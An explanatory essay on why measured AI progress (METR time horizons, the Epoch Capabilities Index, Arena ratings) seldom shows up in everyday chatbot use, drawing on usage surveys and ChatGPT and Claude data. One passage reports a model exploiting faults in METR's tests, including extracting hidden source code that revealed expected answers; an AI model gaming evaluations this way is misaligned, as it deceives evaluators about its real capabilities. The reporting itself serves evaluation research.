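# Why rapid AI progress can go unnoticed in ordinary conversations, and whether its effects on society keep pace

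## Measured progress and everyday experience

A large language model is a computer program trained on huge amounts of text to produce its own, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are built on these models. Developers release new models every few months, and these do much better than older ones on standard tests. On some measures, the growth has been exponential. Yet many people who use a chatbot for everyday questions, such as how to word an email or what to cook with leftover rice, see little change from one model to the next. Both can be true, because test results and everyday experience reflect different things.

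### Capability, perception and change in society

Capability means what a model can do when someone tests it properly, whether or not anybody uses it for that. Perception is what a user notices in the answers. Change in society means that people work, study, look after their health or run their offices differently. People easily confuse the three when they argue about AI. Someone who says that AI has stalled may mean that test scores have stopped rising, that the chatbot answers much as it did last year, or that nobody they know works any differently.

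Suppose a retired teacher asks a chatbot how long to roast a chicken. The developer then switches to a new model that can fix software faults the old one couldn't. The teacher notices nothing, because the old model already gave the right roasting time. A month later the developer makes the chatbot's replies quicker and warmer without changing its abilities, and the teacher thinks it has become cleverer. Meanwhile the town council, which has paid for the same chatbot for a year but hardly used it, reorganises its planning office around it, and applications that took eight weeks now take five. This small change in society needed no new model and made no difference to the teacher's chats.

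So we cannot tell from test scores alone whether daily life has changed, or from users' impressions alone whether models have improved.

### The usual measures

Most evidence about AI capability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Because the tasks stay the same, researchers can compare a model from this year with one from two years ago. However, the score applies only to those tasks, and once models get nearly everything right, the benchmark is saturated, meaning it can no longer measure further improvement.

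METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their ability in a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. It estimates this time for a range of tasks, gives the tasks to a model, and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may work for only a few minutes. Some researchers prefer the horizon at an 80% success rate, which is shorter because the standard is stricter.

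The Epoch Capabilities Index condenses many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, uses a statistical model to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI model together. This puts models on one scale even if they never took the same tests. The index's points don't correspond to anything in everyday use, so it isn't obvious what difference a user would see after a ten-point rise.

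Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, comes closer to measuring what users perceive. Visitors to this public website type in a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The votes are used to calculate each model's Elo rating, a type of score borrowed from chess. The gap between two models' ratings is used to estimate the share of votes the higher-rated one will win. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64%.

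Some tests measure agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal instead of only replying in a chat. For example, a chatbot can explain how to find a cheap flight to Lisbon, while an agent can search the airlines' sites, compare fares and fill in the booking form.

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over each equal period. As an invented example, suppose a model can handle one-minute tasks and that this length has a doubling time of six months. It reaches four minutes after one year, sixteen after two, and 1,024, or about 17 hours, after five. The first six months add one minute, and the last six add 512. If the length instead grew by one minute every six months, it would reach only eleven minutes in five years. With a doubling time of four months, it would reach about 546 hours, more than three months of full-time work.

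### How commentators described the gap

The journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) wrote *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, published in TIME that January, in response to a run of articles declaring that AI had hit a wall. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had suggested in November 2024 that simply making models bigger no longer brought proportional gains, and reporters had described similar slowdowns at Google and Anthropic. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a model with record scores on several difficult benchmarks, but many mainstream news sites did not mention it.

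Lovely argued that AI progress was continuing but had moved to places where most people don't look. His figures are now several model generations old, but they illustrate his point. In June 2023 the best model scored barely above chance on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions. By September 2024 OpenAI's o1 had outscored human specialists on them, and o3 then improved on o1. On SWE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to fix real open problems in popular open-source software, the top score on the verified version rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Lovely also cited a METR comparison of agents with human experts on machine-learning tasks, in which the agents did better when both had two hours to work. The median engineer did better with more time, though even at eight hours the best agents beat well over a third of the experts.

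People who never do graduate-level science or repair software don't get to see any of this, but they do see chatbots make mistakes such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry". Lovely thought that sceptics were using these obvious errors to dismiss advances in specialised fields. He worried that voters and officials who couldn't see the improvement first-hand would ignore it and be unprepared for what came next.

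The essay is more careful than its title. Lovely allowed that the hidden gains of 2024 might amount to less than the earlier jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In a companion post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2025), he said he had been wrong to write in June 2024 that he had seen only marginal improvements since GPT-4. He wrote about AI for a living, so casual users are evidently not the only people who can make this mistake.

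Lovely's argument is weakest on change in society. He wrote that there was some evidence that AI was already speeding up scientific research, and the companion post backed this with a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, which reported that materials scientists with AI tools discovered 44% more materials. MIT later reviewed the paper and concluded that it should be withdrawn from public discourse. TIME removed the reference to the study but kept the sentence about evidence of an acceleration. The benchmark scores don't depend on that paper, but they can't replace it as evidence, because answering hard science questions doesn't show that a model has sped up laboratory research.

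In August 2026, nineteen months after Lovely's essay, a columnist in the Indian newspaper Business Standard made much the same observation but drew nearly the opposite lesson. The columnist grants that models can fully automate basic coding and have begun to solve long-standing problems in mathematics, but writes that most people treat AI as a replacement for a search engine or, in some cases, as a companion. A model may become significantly more powerful, but "the user experience for most people does not shift discernibly." Agents have made little difference even in companies that pay for them. The column cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers survey of the global workforce in which 14% used generative AI daily and 6% used agents.

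Lovely feared that the public was underrating AI. The columnist thought the industry had promised too much and the technology had "under-arrived". They hardly disagree about capability. Lovely cares about what models can do because he expects large consequences later, while the columnist wants to see consequences now and doubts that the technology companies know how to bring them about. But the columnist conflates adoption with technical progress. The 6% of workers who use agents is a measure of adoption, and it would be the same even if those workers found each new agent dramatically better than the last.

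In October 2026 the American radio programme Marketplace discussed the same gap with Kate Moran, a user experience researcher. According to the programme's summary, the vast majority of consumers use free versions of chatbots, mostly to search the web.

### What surveys show about use

Neither Lovely nor the columnist had asked users what they noticed. Pollsters, at least in the United States, have asked many questions about AI, but mostly about who uses it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), for the polling firm Morning Consult, and *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), for Elon University, also give figures on AI use. Edison Research at SSRS's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026) and *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*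 (Edelman, 2026), for Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, are shorter releases on frequent use.

| Source | What US adults reported | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Using AI chatbots at all | 33% (2024) | 49% (February 2026) |
| Laughlin | Using AI chatbots | 31% (May 2024) | 49% (April 2026) |
| Rainie and Anderson | Using a large language model in the past week | 52% (early 2025) | 65% (May 2026) |
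| Edison Research at SSRS | Using any AI chatbot weekly | 52% (February 2026) | 65% (May 2026) |
| Edelman | Using AI at least six days a week | 8% (March 2026) | 19% (August 2026) |

AI use rises in every row, which counts against any claim that it has stood still. The rate of increase is much less certain. Rainie and Anderson and Edison Research both report 65% for May 2026, but the same 13-point rise took more than a year in one series and three months in the other. The levels of use also differ between surveys. Pew found 24% of adults using chatbots daily in February 2026, three times Edelman's figure for near-daily use a month later. Question wording probably explains part of these differences. Pew changed its question between 2024 and 2026, and Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), the October wave of a new monthly tracker, cautions that its own wording changes may affect how people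 report their use.

People's use of chatbots fits the columnist's description better. In Pew's survey, 42% of adults used them to search for information, and 38% of employed adults used them for tasks at work. About a quarter used them for fun, a similar share to make or edit images, and one in five to get medical advice. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll from April, reports 60% for looking up the answer to a question, 40% for clarifying complex topics and 29% for help with work. Some of that work must be programming or data analysis, where a stronger model can make an obvious difference, but looking things up is the most common use.

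Some people do use AI more ambitiously. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, a fifth of language-model users said they had built their own custom AI agent, and among adults under 30 the share was 36%. These shares seem high compared with the 6% of workers in the PricewaterhouseCoopers survey, but people may well mean different things by "agent".

About half of American adults don't use chatbots, so they have no earlier answers to compare with later ones. In the full report of *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), six in ten of these non-users named lack of interest as a major reason, and roughly seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Some of them presumably still encounter AI in the summaries at the top of search results, which 60% of all adults say they read.

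### What surveys show about perceived progress

No good survey appears to have asked the public whether each new model seems better than the last. Pollsters have asked related questions, such as whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly. In a Pew survey, 63% of adults said too quickly and 2% said too slowly. But a person could form that view from reading the news, without having noticed any improvement in a chatbot.

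Laughlin reports the closest evidence, a May 2026 Morning Consult survey that showed 1,048 adults a list of statements about American AI companies. Of those adults, 21% agreed that "their products keep getting better". On a companion list of criticisms, 31% agreed that the companies were moving too fast. The 21% figure doesn't show that the other 79% see no progress, because the statement is about companies' products in general, many respondents don't use them, and nobody was asked to compare one model with the next.

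In Rainie and Anderson's May 2026 poll, 56% of users thought that AI models were smarter than they were, up from 49% in early 2025. This could mean that people noticed better answers, but it could also reflect AI's reputation or the many new users who started between the two polls. Only 18% of adults said that AI already heavily influenced their daily routine, while another 45% expected it to do so within five years.

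An older survey series gives a reason to be wary of people's impressions of how much AI they encounter. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since December 2022 how often people think they interact with AI. The share answering "several times a day" or more fell from 28% in that first month to 22% by February 2024, even though reported use of ChatGPT rose from 18% to 23% between Pew's 2023 and 2024 surveys. Perhaps people had narrowed their idea of what counts as AI once chatbots came along. By February 2026, the share had climbed to 36%.

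Progress could go unnoticed in ordinary conversations for several reasons. Researchers may measure it on scales that do not match anything users can notice. Everyday questions may leave little room for better answers, and developers may put most of their effort into other kinds of work. Many people may not be using the strongest models. Small gains may be hard to detect in a handful of chats, and users may judge answers more harshly as AI in general improves.

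## What grows exponentially, and on which scale

METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, while the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers many of the same models, has risen roughly linearly. Someone who knew only METR's chart would expect a vast improvement from each new model, rather than the modest one they would expect from Epoch AI's. Part of the gap between measured and perceived progress may therefore come from the choice of scale.

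### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it times people and tests AI agents on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to finish as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Where it has no reliable timings, it mostly uses experts' estimates. Each AI agent attempts every task six times, and METR's reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

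METR then fits a curve for each model, which gives the chance of success at any task length:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, h is the model's time horizon in the same unit, and log is the natural logarithm. The positive number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where e is about 2.718, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For example, σ(0) is 0.5, σ(2) is about 0.88 and σ(−1) is about 0.27.

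METR knows t for every task and which attempts succeeded, so it looks for the h and β that best fit the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the same step as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, log h − log t is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Because of the logarithms, only ratios of length matter, so going from a one-minute task to a two-minute task lowers the number inside σ by as much as going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task.

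Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, is one example. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR first estimated that the model had a 50% chance of success on tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% chance on tasks lasting only 27 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 0.58. With that β, the formula gives the model a 71% chance on a one-hour task and a 28% chance on a 24-hour task.

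Suppose a new model has twice that horizon and the same β. On a task of 4 hours 49 minutes, its chance of success is 60%, up from the old model's 50%. This doubling of the horizon raises the success rate by no more than about ten percentage points at any task length, and by much less on tasks of a few minutes, because the old model nearly always succeeded on those.

A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average, and the chance can vary widely between tasks of that length. When METR tested an agent running GPT-5, OpenAI's model from August 2025, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

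### The horizons so far

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the main data points on METR's chart. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could complete tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 about 3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its task suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

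METR had good reason for the warning, because its estimate for Opus 4.6 was already very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 hours to 66, and the lower end is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5. To measure a horizon precisely, METR needs tasks that a model can do and harder ones that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that METR has more often had to guess how long the very long ones take people. She works at METR and doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

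Even the estimate for a single model can change while the model stays the same. METR first put Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes. METR (2026) released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026, and the estimate rose to 320. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. By August the estimate for Opus 4.5 was 293.

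The 80% horizon is closer to what most people would call being able to do a job. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, 27 minutes, was about the same as that of older models, even though its 50% horizon was a record. So a user who cared mainly about reliability would have noticed little improvement in that release. The 80% horizon has risen a lot since. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 critique of these measures, puts it at 4 hours for Mythos Preview, though that is a generous reading.

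Cheating has made the newest models' time horizons harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with its usual agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended so heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating that METR did not consider the measurement robust. To assess Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) relied on five separate tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

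Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

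### Three doubling times

Commentators quote doubling times of about three, four and seven months for the 50% horizon. These figures differ mainly because researchers start counting from different dates. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and suggested that the trend might have sped up in 2024. The January 2026 release gives three more figures.

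| Models counted | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
| Since 2019 (January 2026 estimate) | about 196 days | 3.6 times | METR |
| Since 2023 (January 2026 estimate) | 131 days | 6.9 times | METR |
| Since 2024 (January 2026 estimate) | 89 days | 17 times | METR |

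The popular claim of a doubling "every four months" matches the 131-day figure. The March correction would lengthen the 89-day figure, but probably by only a few days, because a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling.

Forecasters who extend the curve get very different dates depending on whether they assume growth of 3.3 times a year (doubling every seven months) or 17 times a year (doubling every 89 days). The 89-day figure describes the recent past best, but it comes from fewer models over a shorter period and relies on the top of the scale, where the estimates are noisiest. The seven-month figure averages over years in which progress may have been slower.

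All four rates assume that the growth is exponential. METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises faster than any exponential, to the data for models released up to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than either. METR cannot rule out a curve that eventually levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks much like an exponential.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method from software to other fields, such as self-driving and computer use, using less robust data. METR found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

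### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's index uses nearly the same mathematics:

score = σ(α(C − D))

The score is the fraction of a benchmark that the model gets right, adjusted so that all benchmarks use a scale from 0 to 1. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is again the logistic function. The positive number α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With a high α, a small gain in capability produces a large jump in score.

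If α is 1, a model that scores 88% on a benchmark has a capability 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, because σ(2) is about 0.88. A model that scores 27% on the same benchmark is 1 unit below that difficulty, so the first model is 3 units more capable.

Epoch AI gathers the scores of roughly 200 models on about 50 benchmarks and estimates C, D and α together by finding the values that best fit the scores. Most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks, but there is enough overlap to compare them.

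The index's zero and the size of its points are arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the first version and scores 150 now because Epoch AI changed the scale. It makes no sense to say that a model with 150 points is 20% more capable than one with 125, any more than that 24°C is 20% hotter than 20°C.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its later page on GPT-6 Astra give scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, with no obvious change in pace among public models. Anyone who saw only these scores would probably describe AI progress as steady.

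### One picture on two axes

Lewis (August 2026) argued in *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the two charts show essentially the same thing with different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability itself.

In METR's formula, log h takes the place of the model's capability C in Epoch AI's formula, and log t takes the place of the difficulty D. If METR published log h, its curve would be roughly straight too. Because METR publishes h instead, equal steps in log h become equal multiplications of h.

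Lewis then went back to the raw results, the share of METR's tasks that each model solves. Nearly every model takes the whole suite, so this share almost determines a model's horizon. He found that the horizon doubles with each extra 6 percentage points or so. A rise from 50% of the tasks to 68% therefore multiplies the horizon by eight. Progress in the share of tasks solved looks like one straight line up to about 2024 and a steeper one afterwards.

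*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a separate rule of thumb that, among the models METR tested, the index rose about five points with each doubling of the 80% horizon. The index rises 14 to 15 points a year, so the horizon doubles almost three times a year, or about every four months. A straight line on Epoch AI's chart and an exponential with a four-month doubling time on METR's can therefore both be correct for the same models.

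Small steps in ability can turn into huge ratios of time. Lewis thinks this is mostly a fact about people, because the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. He could answer a times-table question far faster than a child who has to work it out, but he would need weeks with textbooks to answer a question that a doctoral student in mathematics can answer in an exam. Few people would say the student is thousands of times better at mathematics. Psychologists who study completion times find a similar pattern, in which differences in ability multiply the time a task takes. METR's own engineers finished tasks from the upkeep of METR's code about ten times faster than the outsiders METR had hired, so the length of a "two-hour task" depends on who is doing it.

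His best example treats the time horizon as a direct measure of capability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released about two and a half months later, had one of 719 minutes. By this measure, the 426-minute gain would exceed all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be about thirty times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Lewis admits that this may be an unfair example, since Opus 4.6 was above the trend and the interval around its estimate is wide. Measured by the 80% horizon, the step was only 40% as large as all the progress before it. But the oddity doesn't depend on one noisy estimate, because each doubling in an exponential adds as much as all the growth before it. Going from 293 minutes to 719 is 1.3 doublings, or about 8 percentage points in the share of tasks solved, which sounds much more like a new version of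 a good product.

The straight line may not show the true shape of progress. Epoch AI assumed the logistic curve, and other curves could fit the benchmark data about as well while stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others. Lewis thinks the choice of curve makes only a small difference to the overall picture and worries more about the benchmarks. Researchers write new tests to separate current models, so the tests change as the models do. If capability were levelling off while each new benchmark picked out finer differences, the index could still rise in a straight line.

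Arena's Elo ratings avoid part of this problem because a gap in points corresponds to an expected share of votes. But a model that won a thousand votes for every one it lost would not be a thousand times better at answering questions; it might just make fewer visible mistakes.

The scales are still good for ranking models. If one model scores higher than another across many tests, it's probably more capable. But the scores don't show how much more capable it is, and claims that AI is "hitting a wall" or "taking off" depend on the size of that difference.

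### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI reported that the best score on its index had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. It checked the result against three other series. The same acceleration appeared in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, but not in WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning problems. Two out of three looks like decent confirmation. An obvious cause is the reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering.

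Lewis suspects that part of the acceleration comes from the tests. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks, about a quarter of the total, with a set of mostly longer ones. A long task has many steps, so a small gain in accuracy at each step can greatly improve the chance of completing the whole task. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the task 67% of the time. A model that improves at a constant rate will therefore seem to speed up when it moves from the short tasks to the long ones. In METR's data, the share of tasks solved starts to climb faster at about 25%, where the short tasks run out.

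He also points to a strange result for Opus 4.6, which failed a few of the short tasks. Changing those failures to successes in the data lowers its estimated horizon by about a quarter, because the best-fitting curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. This suggests that a single curve doesn't describe both short and long tasks well.

The index may be distorted in a similar way. From 2024 researchers published many new benchmarks, mainly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which were the new models' strengths. According to Lewis's figures, these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. If he is right, the index and the time horizons share the same distortion, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. WeirdML, which separates models less sharply, showed no acceleration, as we would expect if he is right.

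But a real speed-up in mathematics and multi-step reasoning would produce much the same data. New tests and a new kind of model arrived together, so we can't cleanly separate their effects with these data. Lewis calls his explanation far from conclusive. The acceleration is probably partly real, at least for the kinds of problem that reasoning models handle well, but the 90% figure is too precise as a measure of how much faster AI in general began to improve.

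A second dispute concerns the past year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined both public models and models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year would bring about as much progress as two years did before.

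Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* takes the finding very seriously, but concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. The pseudonymous reader dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and got a good fit from a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that much of Anthropic's public gain came from catching up with the frontier. The public frontier has stayed close to its earlier trend, gaining roughly 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

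### The case for counting in hours

The best reply to Lewis is that METR measures tasks in hours, which employers pay for, unlike index points. If a firm could give AI two-hour jobs last year and four-hour jobs this year, that is a practical change, even if the underlying ability rose only by the same small step as before. The gain could be larger than the doubling suggests, because someone who delegates a whole day's work doesn't have to stop every half hour to check and explain. On this view, METR's axis is the right one for economic questions, though it may not be the right one for intelligence.

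Lewis grants that "twice as long" is a reasonable candidate for "twice as productive", but he argues that the link is loose. As horizons grew from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software engineers went from finding that AI slowed them down by about 20% to finding, with many caveats, that it sped them up by about 20%. He also thinks the horizon curve can understate change, since it shows nothing special at the time when coding agents changed the way many programmers work.

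METR also qualifies its hour figures. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and an experienced team member would need less time. The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and an automatic check at the end. When METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, performance dropped substantially.

Figures from inside the AI companies, reported in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, suggest that the tasks AI completes 80% of the time in real work are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from the capabilities index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because a task's length depends on who is timed, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster than METR's professionals.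 If this were the only cause, real horizons would be shorter but would double just as often. However, the essay says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would imply. This covers only four months at one company, but if the pattern lasts, it will weaken the economic case for reading the exponential literally.

### What this means for perception

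A person who has used chatbots since 2023 and feels that they get a bit better each year may be right. That impression fits the index, which rises by a similar amount each year, and it fits the share of tasks solved about as well. The length of tasks that AI can complete grows exponentially, but this is easy to miss because few people keep track of how long a chatbot's work would have taken them by hand.

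The impression doesn't prove that the straight line is right, either. Someone who asks only short questions would see little of either curve, and would feel much the same if horizons had doubled twice as often. People who hand over long jobs can see more of the change. With the slope calculated for Opus 4.5, the chance of completing a four-hour task rises from about 53% at a horizon of 293 minutes to 66% at 719 minutes. A programmer with a queue of such tasks would notice fewer failures, but the improvement is much smaller than the more than doubled horizon suggests.

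*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay that Lewis cites, recommends comparing sample outputs side by side as a simpler way to judge how much models have improved. A user could do this by giving an old model and a new one the same task, preferably one long enough that the old model sometimes fails.

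## Why better models make little visible difference to everyday questions

If people mostly ask questions that chatbots already answer well, a better model has little room to improve the answers. Someone who has only a few conversations may never ask a question on which the old and new models differ. How much this explains why progress goes unnoticed depends on what people ask.

### What people ask

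ChatGPT is probably the most widely used chatbot, and OpenAI has published two large sets of figures on its use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is based on one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, randomly sampled from May 2024 to June 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard didn't read the messages. A language model sorted each one into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages for context, and the researchers grouped the categories into seven topics. They checked the method against human judgements of a separate set of conversations, which users had agreed to make public. The sample excludes company accounts, people under 18, logged-out users and anyone who had opted out of sharing messages for training.

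By mid-2025, practical guidance made up 29% of ChatGPT messages, covering how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and questions about health and fitness. Writing and information-seeking each made up about 24%. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise text they supplied. Programming accounted for only 4.2% of messages.

The researchers also sorted messages by intent. About 49% asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, and 11% only expressed a view or a feeling.

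OpenAI has since published a longer series, *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers personal accounts from July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo went through all 24 published files in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026), and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) compares the new series with the earlier study. The table combines their figures, and its last row is what remains after the other five.

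| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% | A running plan for a beginner with a bad knee |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% | A more formal version of an email |
| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% | The qualifying time for a marathon |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% | A picture for a party invitation |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% | A fix for a short program |
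| Everything else | 7.6% | 16.9% | Small talk |

Over the same period, the work-related share of messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2%, and technical help lost about two-thirds of its share. Chatterji and colleagues had already seen the decline in technical help begin, and they suggested that programmers were moving to other tools, such as coding agents, which OpenAI leaves out of these figures. If so, ordinary chats are losing the requests where a better model makes the most obvious difference. The number of technical requests probably still rose, because total ChatGPT messages grew from 451 million a day in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a day a year later.

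Changes of a few percentage points deserve some caution. For June 2025, information-seeking is 18.3% in the new series but 24% in the earlier study, although both used the same classifier instructions. Search Engine Journal found no explanation from OpenAI for the difference.

Claude attracts more programmers, but its use is also becoming more personal. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on the Claude website in February. Personal use had risen from 35% to 42% in three months, and people were asking more simple factual questions, such as those about sports results and the weather. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that a quarter of personal conversations ended in an explanation and 22% in a recommendation, while only 6% produced a document. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average.

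### Cowen's two sectors

In his Marginal Revolution post *How to think about AI progress* (September 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen explains why people who ask everyday questions would see little progress. He borrows an idea from investment theory, that people finish easy, short-term projects before hard, long-term ones, and counts everyday questions among AI's easy projects. The best models, he writes, already have "near-perfect answers for a wide range of queries", so those answers can't get much better. For example, chatbots that correctly count three r's in "strawberry" will still give the same answer in ten years.

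He adds the question "what is the meaning of life?" A spelling question has one right answer, so a model that already gives it can't improve on it. Answers about the meaning of life won't improve much either, but that is because the question is too vague for anyone to specify what a much better answer would contain.

Cowen's second sector consists of hard, concrete problems, such as those in the biosciences or mathematical olympiads. He calls progress there steady and impressive but expects it to take years to reach consumers, partly because clinical trials and drug approvals are slow. He predicts that people will complain about AI's lack of progress and will mostly be wrong. In a later column for The Free Press, he answered "Not much" when asked what could stop or significantly slow AI's advance.

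The post contains no data, and Cowen doesn't say how wide the "wide range" is, but his example does fit his argument. Sceptics were still citing the "strawberry" mistake in January, and by September he could treat it as settled. Anyone who kept asking that question would have seen one clear improvement and then no more.

### Which everyday questions still go wrong

Testing Cowen's claim properly would require checking the answers to a representative sample of everyday questions. No such test seems to be public. In related work, Chatterji and colleagues had a language model judge whether the user seemed pleased with an answer, based on the user's message and the next two messages in the conversation.

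eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises the results. By mid-2025 good reactions were more than four times as common as bad ones, and their share had been growing. The ratio was about seven to one for small talk and personal conversations, but only about two to one for technical help and for images and other media. In another article on the same study, Search Engine Journal reports 4.45 to one for messages that asked for information or advice, and 2.76 to one for those that asked ChatGPT to produce something. Expressed as shares, about 18% of the clear reactions to information and advice were bad, compared with 27% for tasks and about a third for images and technical help.

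The 18% share of bad reactions is weak evidence that ChatGPT's answers fall well short of near-perfect, because a user may thank a chatbot for a confident mistake or complain about a correct answer that is too long. The ratios also leave out everyone who showed no reaction. They are better evidence of how the topics rank. ChatGPT did better at answering questions than at making things, which agrees with Cowen's view that plain questions are easy for AI.

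Images are a contrast, because early image generators made mistakes anyone could see. When ChatGPT gained new image features in April 2025, the share of messages about images and other media jumped, then settled at a higher level than before. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports another rise after a new image model in April 2026. Some of this was surely novelty, but the increases suggest that ordinary users respond to a better model when the old one's results were visibly poor.

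The choices of paying Claude users also fit Cowen's argument. They can switch between faster, cheaper models and Opus, the strongest class of Anthropic model covered by the company's March report. According to the report, they used Opus for 34% of tasks typical of software developers but only 12% of those typical of tutors. Anthropic says one possible reason is that the default model, Sonnet, already handles most educational tasks fairly easily. Students may also be more careful about their usage limits.

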